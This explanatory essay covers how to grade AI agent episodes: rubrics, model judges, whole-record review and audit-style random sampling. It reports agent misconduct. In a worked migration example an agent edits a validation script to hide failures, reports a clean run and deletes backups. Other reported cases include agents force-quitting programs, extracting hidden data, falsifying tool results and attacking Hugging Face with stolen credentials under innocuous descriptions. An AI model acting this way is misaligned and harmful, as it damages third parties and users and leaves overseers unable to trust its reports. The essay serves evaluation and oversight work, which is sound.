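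The partial scores also don't mean that Claude Opus 4.8 did 55 per cent of the work or saved the user 55 per cent of the time. METR's estimate of how long a person would need to repair a submission is closer to what a user wants to know, but it takes much more work to obtain.

### Whether smaller questions get better answers

Partial credit may also make a grader more accurate. A model judging a whole episode must work out what success requires, find the evidence and weigh it all in one verdict. With a rubric, it can look for one thing at a time. Jang and colleagues compared the two methods on 120 episodes by Claude Opus 4.6. In the rubric method, a model judge received all the screenshots and actions with one rubric item at a time and answered yes or no. An episode passed if it met every item. The other method used a judge from an earlier benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, that reads the episode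 and returns one overall verdict. Both judges worked from the record, so the experiment tests the effect of dividing the question and provides little evidence on whether a grader can manage with less of the record.

They measured agreement with people by *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p_o is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of passes at random, then

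κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The overall verdict matched the annotators' on 75.2 per cent of episodes. The published figures imply that the judge passed about 47 per cent of episodes and the annotators about 57 per cent, so they would agree on 49.6 per cent by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.752 − 0.496) / (1 − 0.496), or 0.508. The rubric's verdict matched the annotators' on 92.6 per cent of episodes, with a kappa of 0.849. For single items, raw agreement was almost the same, at 92.3 per cent, but kappa was lower, at 0.788, because most items are met and two graders would agree on them more often by chance.

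The rubric improved the judge almost entirely by stopping it from rejecting good work. The published precision and recall imply that the judge with one overall verdict failed about 21 episodes that the annotators had passed, while the judge with the rubric failed about 2. Episodes that the annotators had failed but the judge passed fell only from about 9 to about 7. If the annotators' verdicts are correct, the share of bad episodes that the judge failed rose from roughly 83 to 87 per cent. The rubric is therefore valuable, but it does little for a user who is worried about false passes.

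The comparison also favours the rubric because the annotators marked each episode item by item, and Jang and colleagues describe no separate human verdict on the whole episode. The judge with the rubric answered the same questions as the annotators, while the other judge may have failed an episode for a reason that no item covered, which would have counted as an error. The judge with the rubric also had instructions for verifying each item and went through the record about six times per episode. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain.

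Qin and colleagues avoided the problem with the human labels by collecting them before the annotators saw any checklist. Five annotators rated the progress of 96 episodes and said which of two attempts at the same task was better. A checklist written for each task agreed with 73.0 per cent of their preferences, compared with 61.3 per cent for a single overall score from the same model judge and 56.9 per cent for a fixed list of five general questions. Splitting the question is therefore not enough by itself, and the items have to suit the task.

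The checklist's advantage shrinks on a stricter comparison. Qin and colleagues also calculated the chance that a randomly chosen episode that passed the official tests has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that failed, counting ties as half. This was 0.689 for the checklist and 0.619 for the overall score, where guessing would give 0.5. On matched episodes, they estimated the checklist's gain at 0.056, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.002 to 0.118. This is weak evidence for the checklist, and both scores are poor substitutes for the tests.

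### Checklists that let the grader abstain

Sometimes a record doesn't show whether the agent met an item, and a judge that must answer yes or no has to guess. Qin and colleagues let the judge abstain and leave those items out of the score. If the judge marks Y of K items as met and N as unmet, the score is Y / (Y + N). They separately report the *evidence coverage*, (Y + N) / K, which is the share of items the judge could decide.

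The coverage has to accompany the score. Suppose a checklist has 10 items, and the judge finds 4 met, 1 unmet and 5 undecidable. The agent scores 0.8 with coverage of 0.5. Another agent with 7 items met and 3 unmet scores 0.7 with full coverage. Preferring the first agent would be rash, because its true share of met items could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. Choosing agents by score alone could also reward an agent for leaving little evidence of its failures.

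Counting every abstention as a failure would remove that advantage but punish agents for gaps in the log. When Qin and colleagues tried it, the average gap between passing and failing episodes widened from 0.338 to 0.445. Part of that increase came from the version of the score they used, in which the official tests had already settled most items for the passing episodes, so the change mostly affected the failing ones. They kept abstentions out of the score.

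On SWE-bench Verified the judge abstained on 42.1 per cent of items. Qin and colleagues could compare a successful attempt with an unsuccessful one on 74 problems, and both attempts received the same score on 58 of them. When the judge abstains, users at least know that the logs can't settle the matter, but it can also be confidently wrong. In another experiment, the researchers took items the judge had marked as met and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible wrong value. The judge changed its answer to no in 73.5 per cent of cases and abstained in a few more, but it still marked about 22 per cent as met.

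### Progress that is worth nothing

Critics object that partial credit rewards work nobody can use. A visa application with 20 of 27 fields correct is still rejected, and the applicant might prefer an empty form to one with seven hidden mistakes. An agent may also earn marks for easy early steps, such as opening the right pages, without ever attempting the hard part.

Designers can avoid some of this by giving points only for results that a user could keep. XLANG Lab reviews its checks to remove credit for shallow intermediate states. In one *Odysseys* task, Claude Opus 4.6 opened seven or eight pages on clinical trials, switched to a script, and never filled in the document the user wanted. It received zero on all 7 items. Designers can also grade an agent that does nothing, since a badly written rubric may contain items that were already true at the start. Qin and colleagues tried this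 with four episodes with no real work, and all four scored zero.

These precautions make it harder for an agent to earn points without making real progress, but half a visa application is still useless. For jobs like that, evaluators should use the completion rate to judge whether an agent is fit to use, and the partial score only to compare agents or find out where they fail.

### Milestones that assume one route

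A list of milestones may describe only the route its author had in mind. Each challenge in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' benchmark has a single solution path, so it is reasonable for the milestones to follow that path in order. In most office work, however, an agent that found a better route would miss several milestones and lose marks, much as it would under the rigid checks on tool calls that Anthropic advises against.

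The usual way to avoid dictating the agent's method is to define milestones by their results. Al-Kaswan and colleagues give credit for recovering a password or gaining access, whichever tool the agent used. Scoring only the final state, without regard to the order of steps, gives the agent more freedom, because it isn't graded on intermediate steps that leave no trace at the end.

Designers sometimes narrow a task to make it gradable. Jang and colleagues had a language model rewrite their tasks so that users ask for visible proof, such as pages left open in separate tabs. An agent that gives the right answer but closes a tab has disobeyed the instruction, so under the task's terms it is fair to deduct the mark. But a user who only wanted the answer would not care about the tab, and an average score over such tasks partly measures how well the agent documents its work for the grader.

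### Errors between the milestones

An agent can get every listed part right and still leave the job incomplete or inconsistent. *INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but doesn't update the schedule and budget that depend on it. The agent would get full marks on a rubric with one item for the booking. The opposite error is harder to spot, because several documents can agree with one another while all relying on the same unsupported assumption.

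They address this by writing criteria for the connections between parts as well as for the parts themselves. Before the task exists, they record which evidence each decision must rest on, which results must agree, and which files must change as a result of each decision. A language model turns these relations into a rubric, and an episode passes only if it meets every mandatory criterion. In the migration, one such criterion would require the new database to contain the same number of payments as the old one, which would have caught agent A's omission.

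The method depends on knowing the connections in advance. Hao and colleagues can list them because they construct the tasks themselves, but a company that gives its agent a real job knows only some of them. Their main experiments also train models on the tasks and measure how much the models improve, which is only indirect evidence that the rubrics catch more errors.

### Side effects that no item names

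A rubric can deduct marks only for what its author thought to check. *OSWORLD 2.0* shows what else can go wrong. In one task, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site and exposed a secret access key in one of the files. In another, an agent detected that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free disk space but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

XLANG Lab wrote side-effect checks for a subset of the tasks and reports the results separately from the main score. Separate reporting makes sense because no number of missing form fields is equivalent to a leaked key. But an agent can then have an excellent partial score despite a serious safety failure, and a reader who sees only the score will not know about the failure. A gate would prevent this for any harm that somebody has named. To catch other harm, the designers would need to compare the full state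 before and after the episode.

The researchers also studied how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved in 216 episodes, one per model for each task. When the agents met obstacles, in about 14 per cent of tasks they extracted hidden data from applications, and in about 33 per cent they bypassed the user interface. One agent repeatedly force-quit an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. XLANG Lab found this behaviour by reviewing records of the agents' actions.

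## The case for reading the whole record

Supporters of whole-record review argue that many important discoveries, such as XLANG Lab's about the office program that an agent kept force-quitting, require reading the whole record. A grader can tell from a finished file or a list of milestones how far the agent got, but she has to see the steps to learn why it got no further, whether the test was broken, or whether the agent cheated, gave up or refused.

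Britain's AI Security Institute gives four reasons for not relying on the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. First, the rate doesn't show why attempts fail. Second, two agents with the same rate may differ in safety, for example if one misreports its progress. Third, the rate doesn't show whether better tools or instructions would have raised it. Fourth, a bug in the test can make a capable agent look weak.

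### Different failures with the same score

The Institute's cybersecurity exercise shows how much a pass rate can hide. It tested nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, ranging from trivial to expert level. The 6,390 records work out to ten attempts by each model at each task.

Pass/fail grading counts all of the following failures the same as a failure of skill. One agent refused to comply in 10 per cent of its attempts. Another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30 per cent. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30 per cent of their messages they said in some form that the task was unsolvable with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one every turn.

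Counting interrupted attempts as failures can make a large difference to an agent's score. Suppose an agent passes 40 per cent of its attempts and a policy detector cuts off another 30 per cent. The agent's pass rate on the attempts it could finish is 57 per cent (0.40 / 0.70). If the interrupted tasks were no harder than the rest, 57 per cent is the better estimate of how often the model would succeed for an attacker who bypassed the detector.

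A single record is often not enough to show that an agent has a habit. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a longer account of the same work, recommends looking for consistent patterns in an agent's activity across many different tasks. The reader also needs to know the tasks. When an agent declares a task unsolvable, the reader can't tell whether it gave up too early or reported correctly without knowing whether a solution exists.

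### How reviewers work through a long record

The most thorough method is to read every step in order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people do this for 305 computer tasks in *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA. Each task has a list of subgoals the agent must complete in sequence. At every step, an annotator records which subgoal the agent is pursuing, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress on it, and whether the step completes it.

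In an example from the annotators' guidelines, the agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title and save the file under a new name. When the agent clicks the button for a new slide, the annotator marks the second subgoal, adding the slide, as feasible, advanced and completed. Checking afterwards that the slide is there usually doesn't count as progress.

Searching thousands of records for a phrase or a command is much faster than reading them, but it finds only what somebody thought to search for. A model judge can recognise behaviour that has no fixed wording. The reviewer gives it a list of defined categories, and it assigns one to each step or segment. The list should include "none of the above", because a judge that must choose among unsuitable categories can be consistent and still wrong.

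*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs that combines these methods. Some of its scanners use no model and extract facts from the log, such as when a human operator sent a message. Others ask model judges to label the agent's activities. The software then builds a report in which a reader can click from each label or summary to the steps behind it and check it herself.

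Transect also merges the logs of *sub-agents*, the agents to which a main agent delegates parts of the job. It numbers every model output in a single sequence and gives each sub-agent its own lane on the timeline. The reader can then see, for example, that the main agent launched several reviewers just after drafting a chapter. The numbering doesn't measure elapsed time and doesn't always show which of two agents acted first.

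### A research project with 79 sub-agents

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate the software on one long episode. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, and a human operator sent 57 messages. The episode generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One person would need about 650 hours to read that much if it were ordinary prose, assuming three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

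A model judge labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs and found two that formed hypotheses, 56 that reflected on the work and 27 that interpreted evidence. Reviewing and writing the paper used about three quarters of the 14.5 million tokens, while devising a solution used about 22,000. The episode also began with a long setup of tools and permissions, during which the operator often had to help. A grader who saw only the finished paper might notice that it lacked new ideas, but she wouldn't know how little of the work had gone into finding any.

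Pilditch and colleagues caution that the agent may have done little creative work because it preferred writing, because the setup gave it poor support, or because some of its reasoning never reached the log. The judge could also have missed hypotheses because it gave each output only one main label. Transect can't distinguish these explanations. Pilditch and colleagues state that the case does not establish how capable the agent is at research, whether the labels are valid, or whether the operator's messages changed its behaviour. To establish these things, they would need repeated attempts at several tasks, independent labels from experts and a statistical model.

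The judge gave 82 per cent of outputs the same label in all five readings. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but they could still be wrong, especially as the judge and the model whose work it labelled were both Claude Opus 4.7.

The sub-agents present a bigger problem. They accounted for 89 per cent of the tokens, and Transect labelled them by what the main agent had asked them to do. A sub-agent told to check citations would appear in the report as a citation-checker even if it had invented citations. Pilditch and colleagues checked the finished paper's 46 references against public registries and could not confirm 18 of them, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. Unconfirmed references aren't necessarily invented, but the result is a useful warning, and it came from checking the end product rather than the record.

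### Sixteen hours of human work per task

*OSWorld-Pro* gives the clearest measurement of how much work it takes to label whole records and how well a model can do it. The 305 records average 55 steps, with four labels per step, for a total of 67,264 labels. An annotator spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task, and the whole project took more than 5,000 person-hours, or over 16 hours per task.

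That is about 18 minutes per step. An annotator and a reviewer each labelled every step, so each person spent roughly 9 minutes on it. The expert in the invented migration needs only a minute per step because she is looking for faults, not answering four formal questions. At the annotators' pace, her 400 steps would take 60 hours.

The work produced consistent labels. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the annotators and reviewers, who at first did not see each other's answers. The other columns compare the annotators' labels with those of a reviewer and of the best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

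| Question about the step | Kappa between two people | Reviewer's score | Model judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The scores are *macro-F1*, which prevents a judge from doing well just by giving the commonest answer. For each answer, yes and no, let P be the share of the judge's uses of it that are correct, and R the share of the true cases that the judge finds. Then

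F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two results, here multiplied by 100.

The model judge was right about the final status of 94.1 per cent of subgoals, and the human reviewers were right about 95.6 per cent. For a developer who wants to give partial credit for completed subgoals, the judge is nearly as good as a human reviewer, at least on records of this length. Judges may do worse on longer records.

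The judge is poor at assessing feasibility. It scored 61.9, which is closer to the 46 or so it would get by calling every subgoal feasible than to the reviewer's 91.6. People marked the subgoal as infeasible at 15.3 per cent of steps and the judge at only 5.1 per cent, so the judge found at most a third of the cases. Letting it reason for longer made this worse, as the same model marked 9.7 per cent with no reasoning.

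Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, because a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. That can explain only part of the gap, since two people agreed well on the same question. The weakness matters because finding broken tasks is one of the main reasons to read records. A judge that misses them will attribute the failure to the agent when the task was impossible.

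None of the four questions is about harmful or rule-breaking steps, so these scores don't show how well a judge would catch the edited validation script in the migration. But the labels do show wasted effort. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions, which a check of the final files would not have revealed.

### Eighty-two cents per task

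Wang and colleagues put the total cost of the best judge at $249.60. This matches their token counts for one pass over all 305 tasks, at about 82 cents per task. The judge read an average of 144,566 tokens per task and wrote 12,004, priced at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost about 5 cents per task and correctly judged the final status of 91.2 per cent of subgoals.

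These are estimates from list prices, and they leave out the work of designing the judge. Wang and colleagues first asked the judge separately about every combination of step and subgoal, about 500 for an average task. They then tried going through the steps in order, telling the judge which subgoals it had already identified, and finally sent each record in a single request with all its screenshots. Only the GPT-5.6 models could accept requests that large, so a team that uses another company's models may have to divide its records. The 82 cents also excludes the human labels used to measure the judge's errors.

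### Thirteen hundred records in six days

The records in *OSWorld-Pro* are short compared with those that investigators may face after an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed the records over six days at OpenAI's offices (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

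The investigators had about 1,300 agents' records, many of them several million tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Even if each record were only one million tokens long, one person reading at the pace assumed above would need more than thirty working years to read them all. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. In twelve sweeps of the records, the model looked for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with logs, and rated what it found from 1 to 5. Copies of the model then examined the highest-rated examples and a random selection of others, and wrote summaries.

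The investigators themselves read many of the messages and selected parts of many records, along with some random excerpts. The models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read much of the output from several sweeps. They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per record. That is far more than 82 cents, but these records were much longer, and the total includes repeated sweeps and all the follow-up work.

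The review did find a fault in the test. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Pass/fail scoring would have penalised agents for honest failures on those tasks.

METR also says its searches could not exclude rare but more serious cases of deception, or the possibility that the model doing the analysis had misled the investigators. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were copies of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agreed scope excluded two questions that investigators could hardly have answered from the records of one incident: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

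### Time and attention

The obvious objection to whole-record review is that people can't read fast enough. METR still had much left to read after its six days, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months. An evaluator with a new model to test every few weeks can't spend that long on each one.

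A reader also has to connect events that may be far apart, such as the edit to the migration's validation script and the clean run that followed, and she gets more tired with each routine step she reads between them. Reading more slowly therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

*OSWorld-Pro* provides some indirect evidence of this difficulty. At first, reviewers read an annotator's labels and commented on them. They pointed out particular errors well but found it hard to give comprehensive feedback on such long tasks. Wang and colleagues then had each reviewer label the whole record before seeing the annotator's work, and software highlighted the differences. If the two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of steps, the task went back for revision. This makes it harder for a reviewer to skim and approve, but it doubles the reading.

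Model judges don't get tired, but they make other errors. METR's analysis models, for example, missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors, but also that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the models.

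### Gaps in the record

A reader can study every entry in a log and still miss what the agent did. Many of the records METR received were missing small portions, apparently in part because the agents' working environments had restarted, and some seemed to end early. At least 96 of the records, about 7 per cent, contained tool results that the agents had falsified. METR saw only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but an earlier sweep for deception had missed them, and METR points out that better falsifications would have been harder to detect. METR found no case of an agent successfully changing older log entries but couldn't rule it out.

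The investigators tested how complete their collection was by choosing 100 messages at random and searching the records for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable author of 6 more, but could not explain the last one. METR concluded that its records included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the message activity, and contained a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself. "Well over" is slightly generous, because one failure in 100 is also compatible with about 5 per cent of the messages coming from agents outside the collection.

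The check was worth making because OpenAI's earlier set of records was incomplete. OpenAI had assembled about 285 records by searching for signs of the intrusion, and it later estimated that they contained only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. Reviewers who had read every word of them would still have missed most of what happened.

Gaps can also hide how agents used one another's work. In the research project, Transect found 922 cases where one session read a file that another had written, but neither fixed rules nor the model judge could establish the purpose of 558 of those reads. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the software could analyse direct messages and some commands it currently leaves out, and that future logs could record the results of reading a file, the file's version and what each sub-agent sent back. Such logging has to be in place before the episode starts.

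### Reasons that the agent gives

Many records include the model's written reasoning, which can be the quickest way to understand a puzzling action. But this reasoning may not describe what led to the action. An agent may omit a reason or give a respectable one for a choice it would have made anyway. Some providers supply only a summary of the reasoning, or none at all.

In one sweep, METR looked for agents that shaped their written reasoning to fool the automatic scorer, and found no evidence of this. METR used a model for that search too, so the result is only mildly reassuring. Even honest reasoning can be obscure, and the investigators were sometimes unsure what a passage meant.

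A model judge may also be too ready to accept the agent's point of view. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The model that reviewed the episode didn't clearly call this malicious or deceptive. When the investigators asked another model to review the episode again, it suggested that the first model might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the action.

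It is therefore safer to grade what the agent did and to use its stated reasons as clues about where to look. In the migration, the agent might write that it is skipping corrupted records so that the validation can finish. The expert may never find out whether the agent believed this, but she can see that it changed the script to ignore failures and then reported a clean run, which is enough to reject the work.

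## The case for random spot checks of steps

An expert with 40 minutes for the migration can't read a record that takes 400 minutes. If she uses a random number generator to pick 40 steps, she can calculate how likely she is to miss a fault. Reading the first 40 steps, or the 40 that look most interesting, wouldn't tell her how many faults to expect in the other 360. Random selection also gives every step some chance of inspection, including steps nobody thought to write a milestone for.

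Financial auditors have the same problem, because they can't check every invoice of a large company. They have known about random sampling since at least 1933, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*. Two current standards govern how they use it: IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), which is the Irish regulator's edition of an international standard, and *AS 2315* from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of listed American companies. The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the harm is too great to accept any uncertainty, the auditor has to examine everything.

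### How auditors sample

Auditors use *attribute sampling* to estimate how often something happens, such as a payment going out without the required approval. The auditor first sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest rate of such lapses at which she would still rely on the company's procedure. The sample size depends on this rate, the rate she expects, and the risk she will accept of trusting a bad procedure.

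In the PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate is 5 per cent and the auditor checks 60 items. She may conclude that the true rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5 per cent if she finds no lapses, but not if she finds two or more. If 5 per cent of payments lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would contain no lapses only 4.6 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰), but it would contain two or fewer 42 per cent of the time.

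In the migration, a tolerable rate of 5 per cent would allow 20 faulty steps. The record contains 4, or 1 per cent, so an expert who passed it on this test would be right about the rate. But the company still lost its backups, and a low error rate elsewhere doesn't make up for that.

Discovery sampling fits this case better. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes auditors who expect every item to comply and often take action if they find even one that doesn't. They choose a sample large enough to probably include at least one bad item if a given number exist. For an agent's episode, the action might be to reject the work or read the rest of the record.

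Finding one bad step can be enough because it shows the expert where to look next. When several errors share a feature, IAASA suggests that the auditor may examine every item with that feature, and warns that the errors may be intentional. An expert who sampled one edit to the validation script would check every other step that touched the script and find the other two edits.

### The chance of missing every bad step

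Suppose a record has N steps, D of them bad, and the expert reads n at random without reading any step twice. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N, and all are equally likely. A sample misses every bad step only if all its n steps come from the N − D good ones, and there are C(N − D, n) samples like that. So

P(miss every bad step) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n).

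Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, use this formula to decide how many voting precincts officials should recount by hand after an election. They also show that swapping the numbers of bad and sampled items gives the same result, which makes the calculation easier. For the migration, imagine placing the 4 bad steps one at a time among the 400 positions, 360 of which the expert won't read. The chance that all 4 land in unread positions is

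360/400 × 359/399 × 358/398 × 357/397 = 0.655.

The expert therefore has a 34.5 per cent chance of catching at least one bad step. To raise this to 95 per cent, she would have to read 211 steps, more than half the record. Her chance of drawing the deletion in particular is 10 per cent, and to raise that to 95 per cent she would have to read 380 steps.

The same formula gives the results for other numbers of bad steps.

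| Bad steps among 400 | Chance that 40 random steps include at least one | Steps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 380 |
| 2 | 19.0% | 311 |
| 4 | 34.5% | 211 |
| 10 | 65.6% | 103 |
| 20 | 88.5% | 55 |
| 40 | 98.8% | 28 |

If an agent goes wrong in one step out of ten, half an hour of reading will almost certainly reveal it.

When a fault affects a fixed share of the steps, the length of the record matters less than people expect. Aslam and colleagues compare this to well-mixed sand with a few black grains, where a handful will probably include a black one whether it comes from a bucket or a beach. But the most worrying faults don't usually become more numerous as the record gets longer. If the migration took 4,000 steps and still had 4 bad ones, the expert would have to read about 2,100 steps for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, and 3,800 for the same chance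 of catching the deletion.

### What a clean sample shows

If the expert reads her 40 steps and finds nothing wrong, she can use the formula to work out how many bad steps the record could still contain. If there were 27, she would draw 40 good steps 5.2 per cent of the time, and if there were 28, 4.7 per cent of the time. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the record contains at most 27 bad steps.

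A rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. If each step is bad with probability p, the chance that n independent draws are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 40 clean steps it gives 7.5 per cent, or 30 steps out of 400. The exact figure is a little lower because the expert doesn't read the same step twice.

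Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. A developer who has found no misbehaviour in a few dozen steps has about as little evidence that it is rare as the surgeons with the smaller series had about these injuries.

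The upper limit can be far above a reasonable estimate of the risk, though. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new dye for X-ray examinations that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent, but the old dye had caused such reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients. Combining the new data with a reasonable judgement based on the old dye gave an estimate of about 0.02 per cent.

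The expert can do the same if she knows the agent. Suppose about 1 step in 100 was faulty in the agent's earlier records, and she gives that experience as much weight as reading 100 steps. After 40 clean steps, she would count 1 fault in 140 steps and expect between 2 and 3 bad steps among the 360 she hasn't read. This is far below 27 and close to the truth. But a clean sample still isn't enough reason to accept the migration, since one of those expected bad steps could be a deletion.

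### Single steps or segments

The expert could also divide the record into 40 segments of 10 steps and read 4 of them, which would again take 40 minutes. If the 3 edits to the script are in one segment and the deletion is in another, 2 of the 40 segments are faulty. She misses both with probability 36/40 × 35/39, or 80.8 per cent, so she catches a fault only 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent when she samples single steps.

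Either way, her sample contains 0.4 bad steps on average. But with segments she sees all 3 edits or none, and seeing 3 is hardly more useful than seeing 1. If the edits crossed the boundary between two segments, she would see at least one of them 27.7 per cent of the time.

IAASA warns against drawing conclusions about a whole population from a block of neighbouring items, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. The expert can reduce this problem by drawing several segments at random. But if she draws 4 segments containing 40 steps in total, for most purposes she should treat them as a sample of 4.

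Segments show the expert the context of a step, an advantage that the formula leaves out. A change that makes a script skip certain records can look like a routine repair, but she is much more likely to understand what happened if she also sees the failures just before it and the clean run just after. With a single step, she may have to go back to the log for that context. If that takes one extra minute per step, she can read only 20 single steps in 40 minutes, and her chance of catching something drops to 18.6 per cent, slightly worse than with segments. Single steps are therefore better only when she can judge them quickly.

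Preparation can save some of that time. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, sends cases to people only when its automatic checks can't settle them. Each reviewer receives the relevant segment, the applicable policy, the automatic results and evidence about the state of the environment. The benchmark also logs what changed at each step, so a reviewer could see that a folder had disappeared even if the command returned no text. Software could prepare similar packets for steps drawn at random.

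The expert could also read at regular intervals, such as every tenth step from a random starting point. The 3 adjacent edits would then be less likely to all fall between the steps she reads. She has a 40 per cent chance of reading at least one of the edits or the deletion, or 30 per cent if the deletion falls at the same place in the cycle of ten as one of the edits. But auditors have to make sure that the interval doesn't match a pattern in the data. If an agent saved its work every tenth step, she might read all of the saves or none of them.

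### Choosing the steps that can do harm

Most of the 400 steps only read files or look things up, and they are unlikely to cause lasting damage. If the expert draws her 40 steps from the 60 that write, delete or send something, she misses all 4 bad ones with probability

20/60 × 19/59 × 18/58 × 17/57 = 0.0099.

With no more reading than before, she catches at least one of them 99.0 per cent of the time and the deletion 66.7 per cent of the time. She needs to read only 31 steps for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with 211 if she samples from the whole record.

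Auditors call this kind of grouping *stratification*. Under the PCAOB's standard, they should also examine every item for which they can't justify accepting the risk of sampling, such as one that could be seriously wrong on its own. By that reasoning, the expert should read every step that deletes something. With only 60 risky steps, she could read them all, and sampling makes more sense when a record contains thousands.

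When items differ greatly in value, auditors often use *monetary unit sampling*, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its recorded value. They line up the recorded amounts end to end and select a dollar at regular intervals, together with the item it belongs to. If the interval is $500, a $50 invoice has a 10 per cent chance of selection, and an $800 invoice is certain to be selected. An item recorded at zero can't be selected, so the auditor has to examine such items separately, as the National Academies point out.

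An agent's steps can be weighted by possible harm instead of money. Suppose 5 of the 60 risky steps delete something. The expert gives each deletion 50 points, each of the other 55 risky steps 10 points, and each of the remaining 340 steps 1 point, for a total of 1,140. Forty evenly spaced selections would fall 28.5 points apart, so every deletion is certain to be included. She reads those 5 and spreads her other 35 selections over the remaining 890 points, one every 25.4 points. Each of the other risky steps then has a 39 per cent chance of selection, and each step that only reads has a 4 per cent chance. The 3 adjacent edits cover 30 points, which is longer than the interval, so in 40 minutes she is certain to draw at least one of them as well as the deletion.

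This result is less impressive than it looks, because whoever set the weights already suspected that deletions would be the problem. The method assumes that an invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount, but there is no comparable limit for a step. If the agent deleted the folder by running a harmless-sounding maintenance script, the software might give that step 1 point, and the step's chance of being selected would fall from 100 to about 4 per cent.

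If the expert drew all 40 steps from the risky group, she could not select a deletion that had been sorted into the wrong group. She can reduce this danger by reading 35 of the 60 risky steps and 5 of the other 340. Her chance of catching at least one of the 4 bad steps drops only from 99.0 to 97.4 per cent, and her chance of catching the deletion from 66.7 to 58.3 per cent. She would still have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of selecting a deletion in the wrong group, but she would have some evidence about all parts of the record.

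She also has to count the two groups separately, because each step she reads from the risky group represents fewer than 2 steps, while each of the 5 she reads from the other group represents 68. If she finds 2 bad steps among the 35 and none among the 5, her estimate for the whole record is 60 × 2/35, or about 3.4 bad steps. If she also finds one among the 5, the estimate rises by 68. Five steps are too few to estimate a rate for 340, so this wouldn't mean that there are probably 70 bad steps.

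If the expert picks only the steps that look suspicious, she may find more faults, but she can't calculate a fault rate for the whole record. *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook from the OCC, a US bank regulator, tells examiners the same thing about samples they choose by judgement. The expert can still check suspicious steps as well as a random sample, as long as she keeps the random sample's results separate.

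### What these percentages assume

We have assumed so far that the expert recognises every bad step she reads. Aslam and colleagues make the same assumption, which is reasonable when officials only have to compare a machine's count with a hand count. It is much less reasonable when an expert has to judge a small change to a validation script. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may fail to recognise an error in a document she examines, and that even checking every item might not help then.

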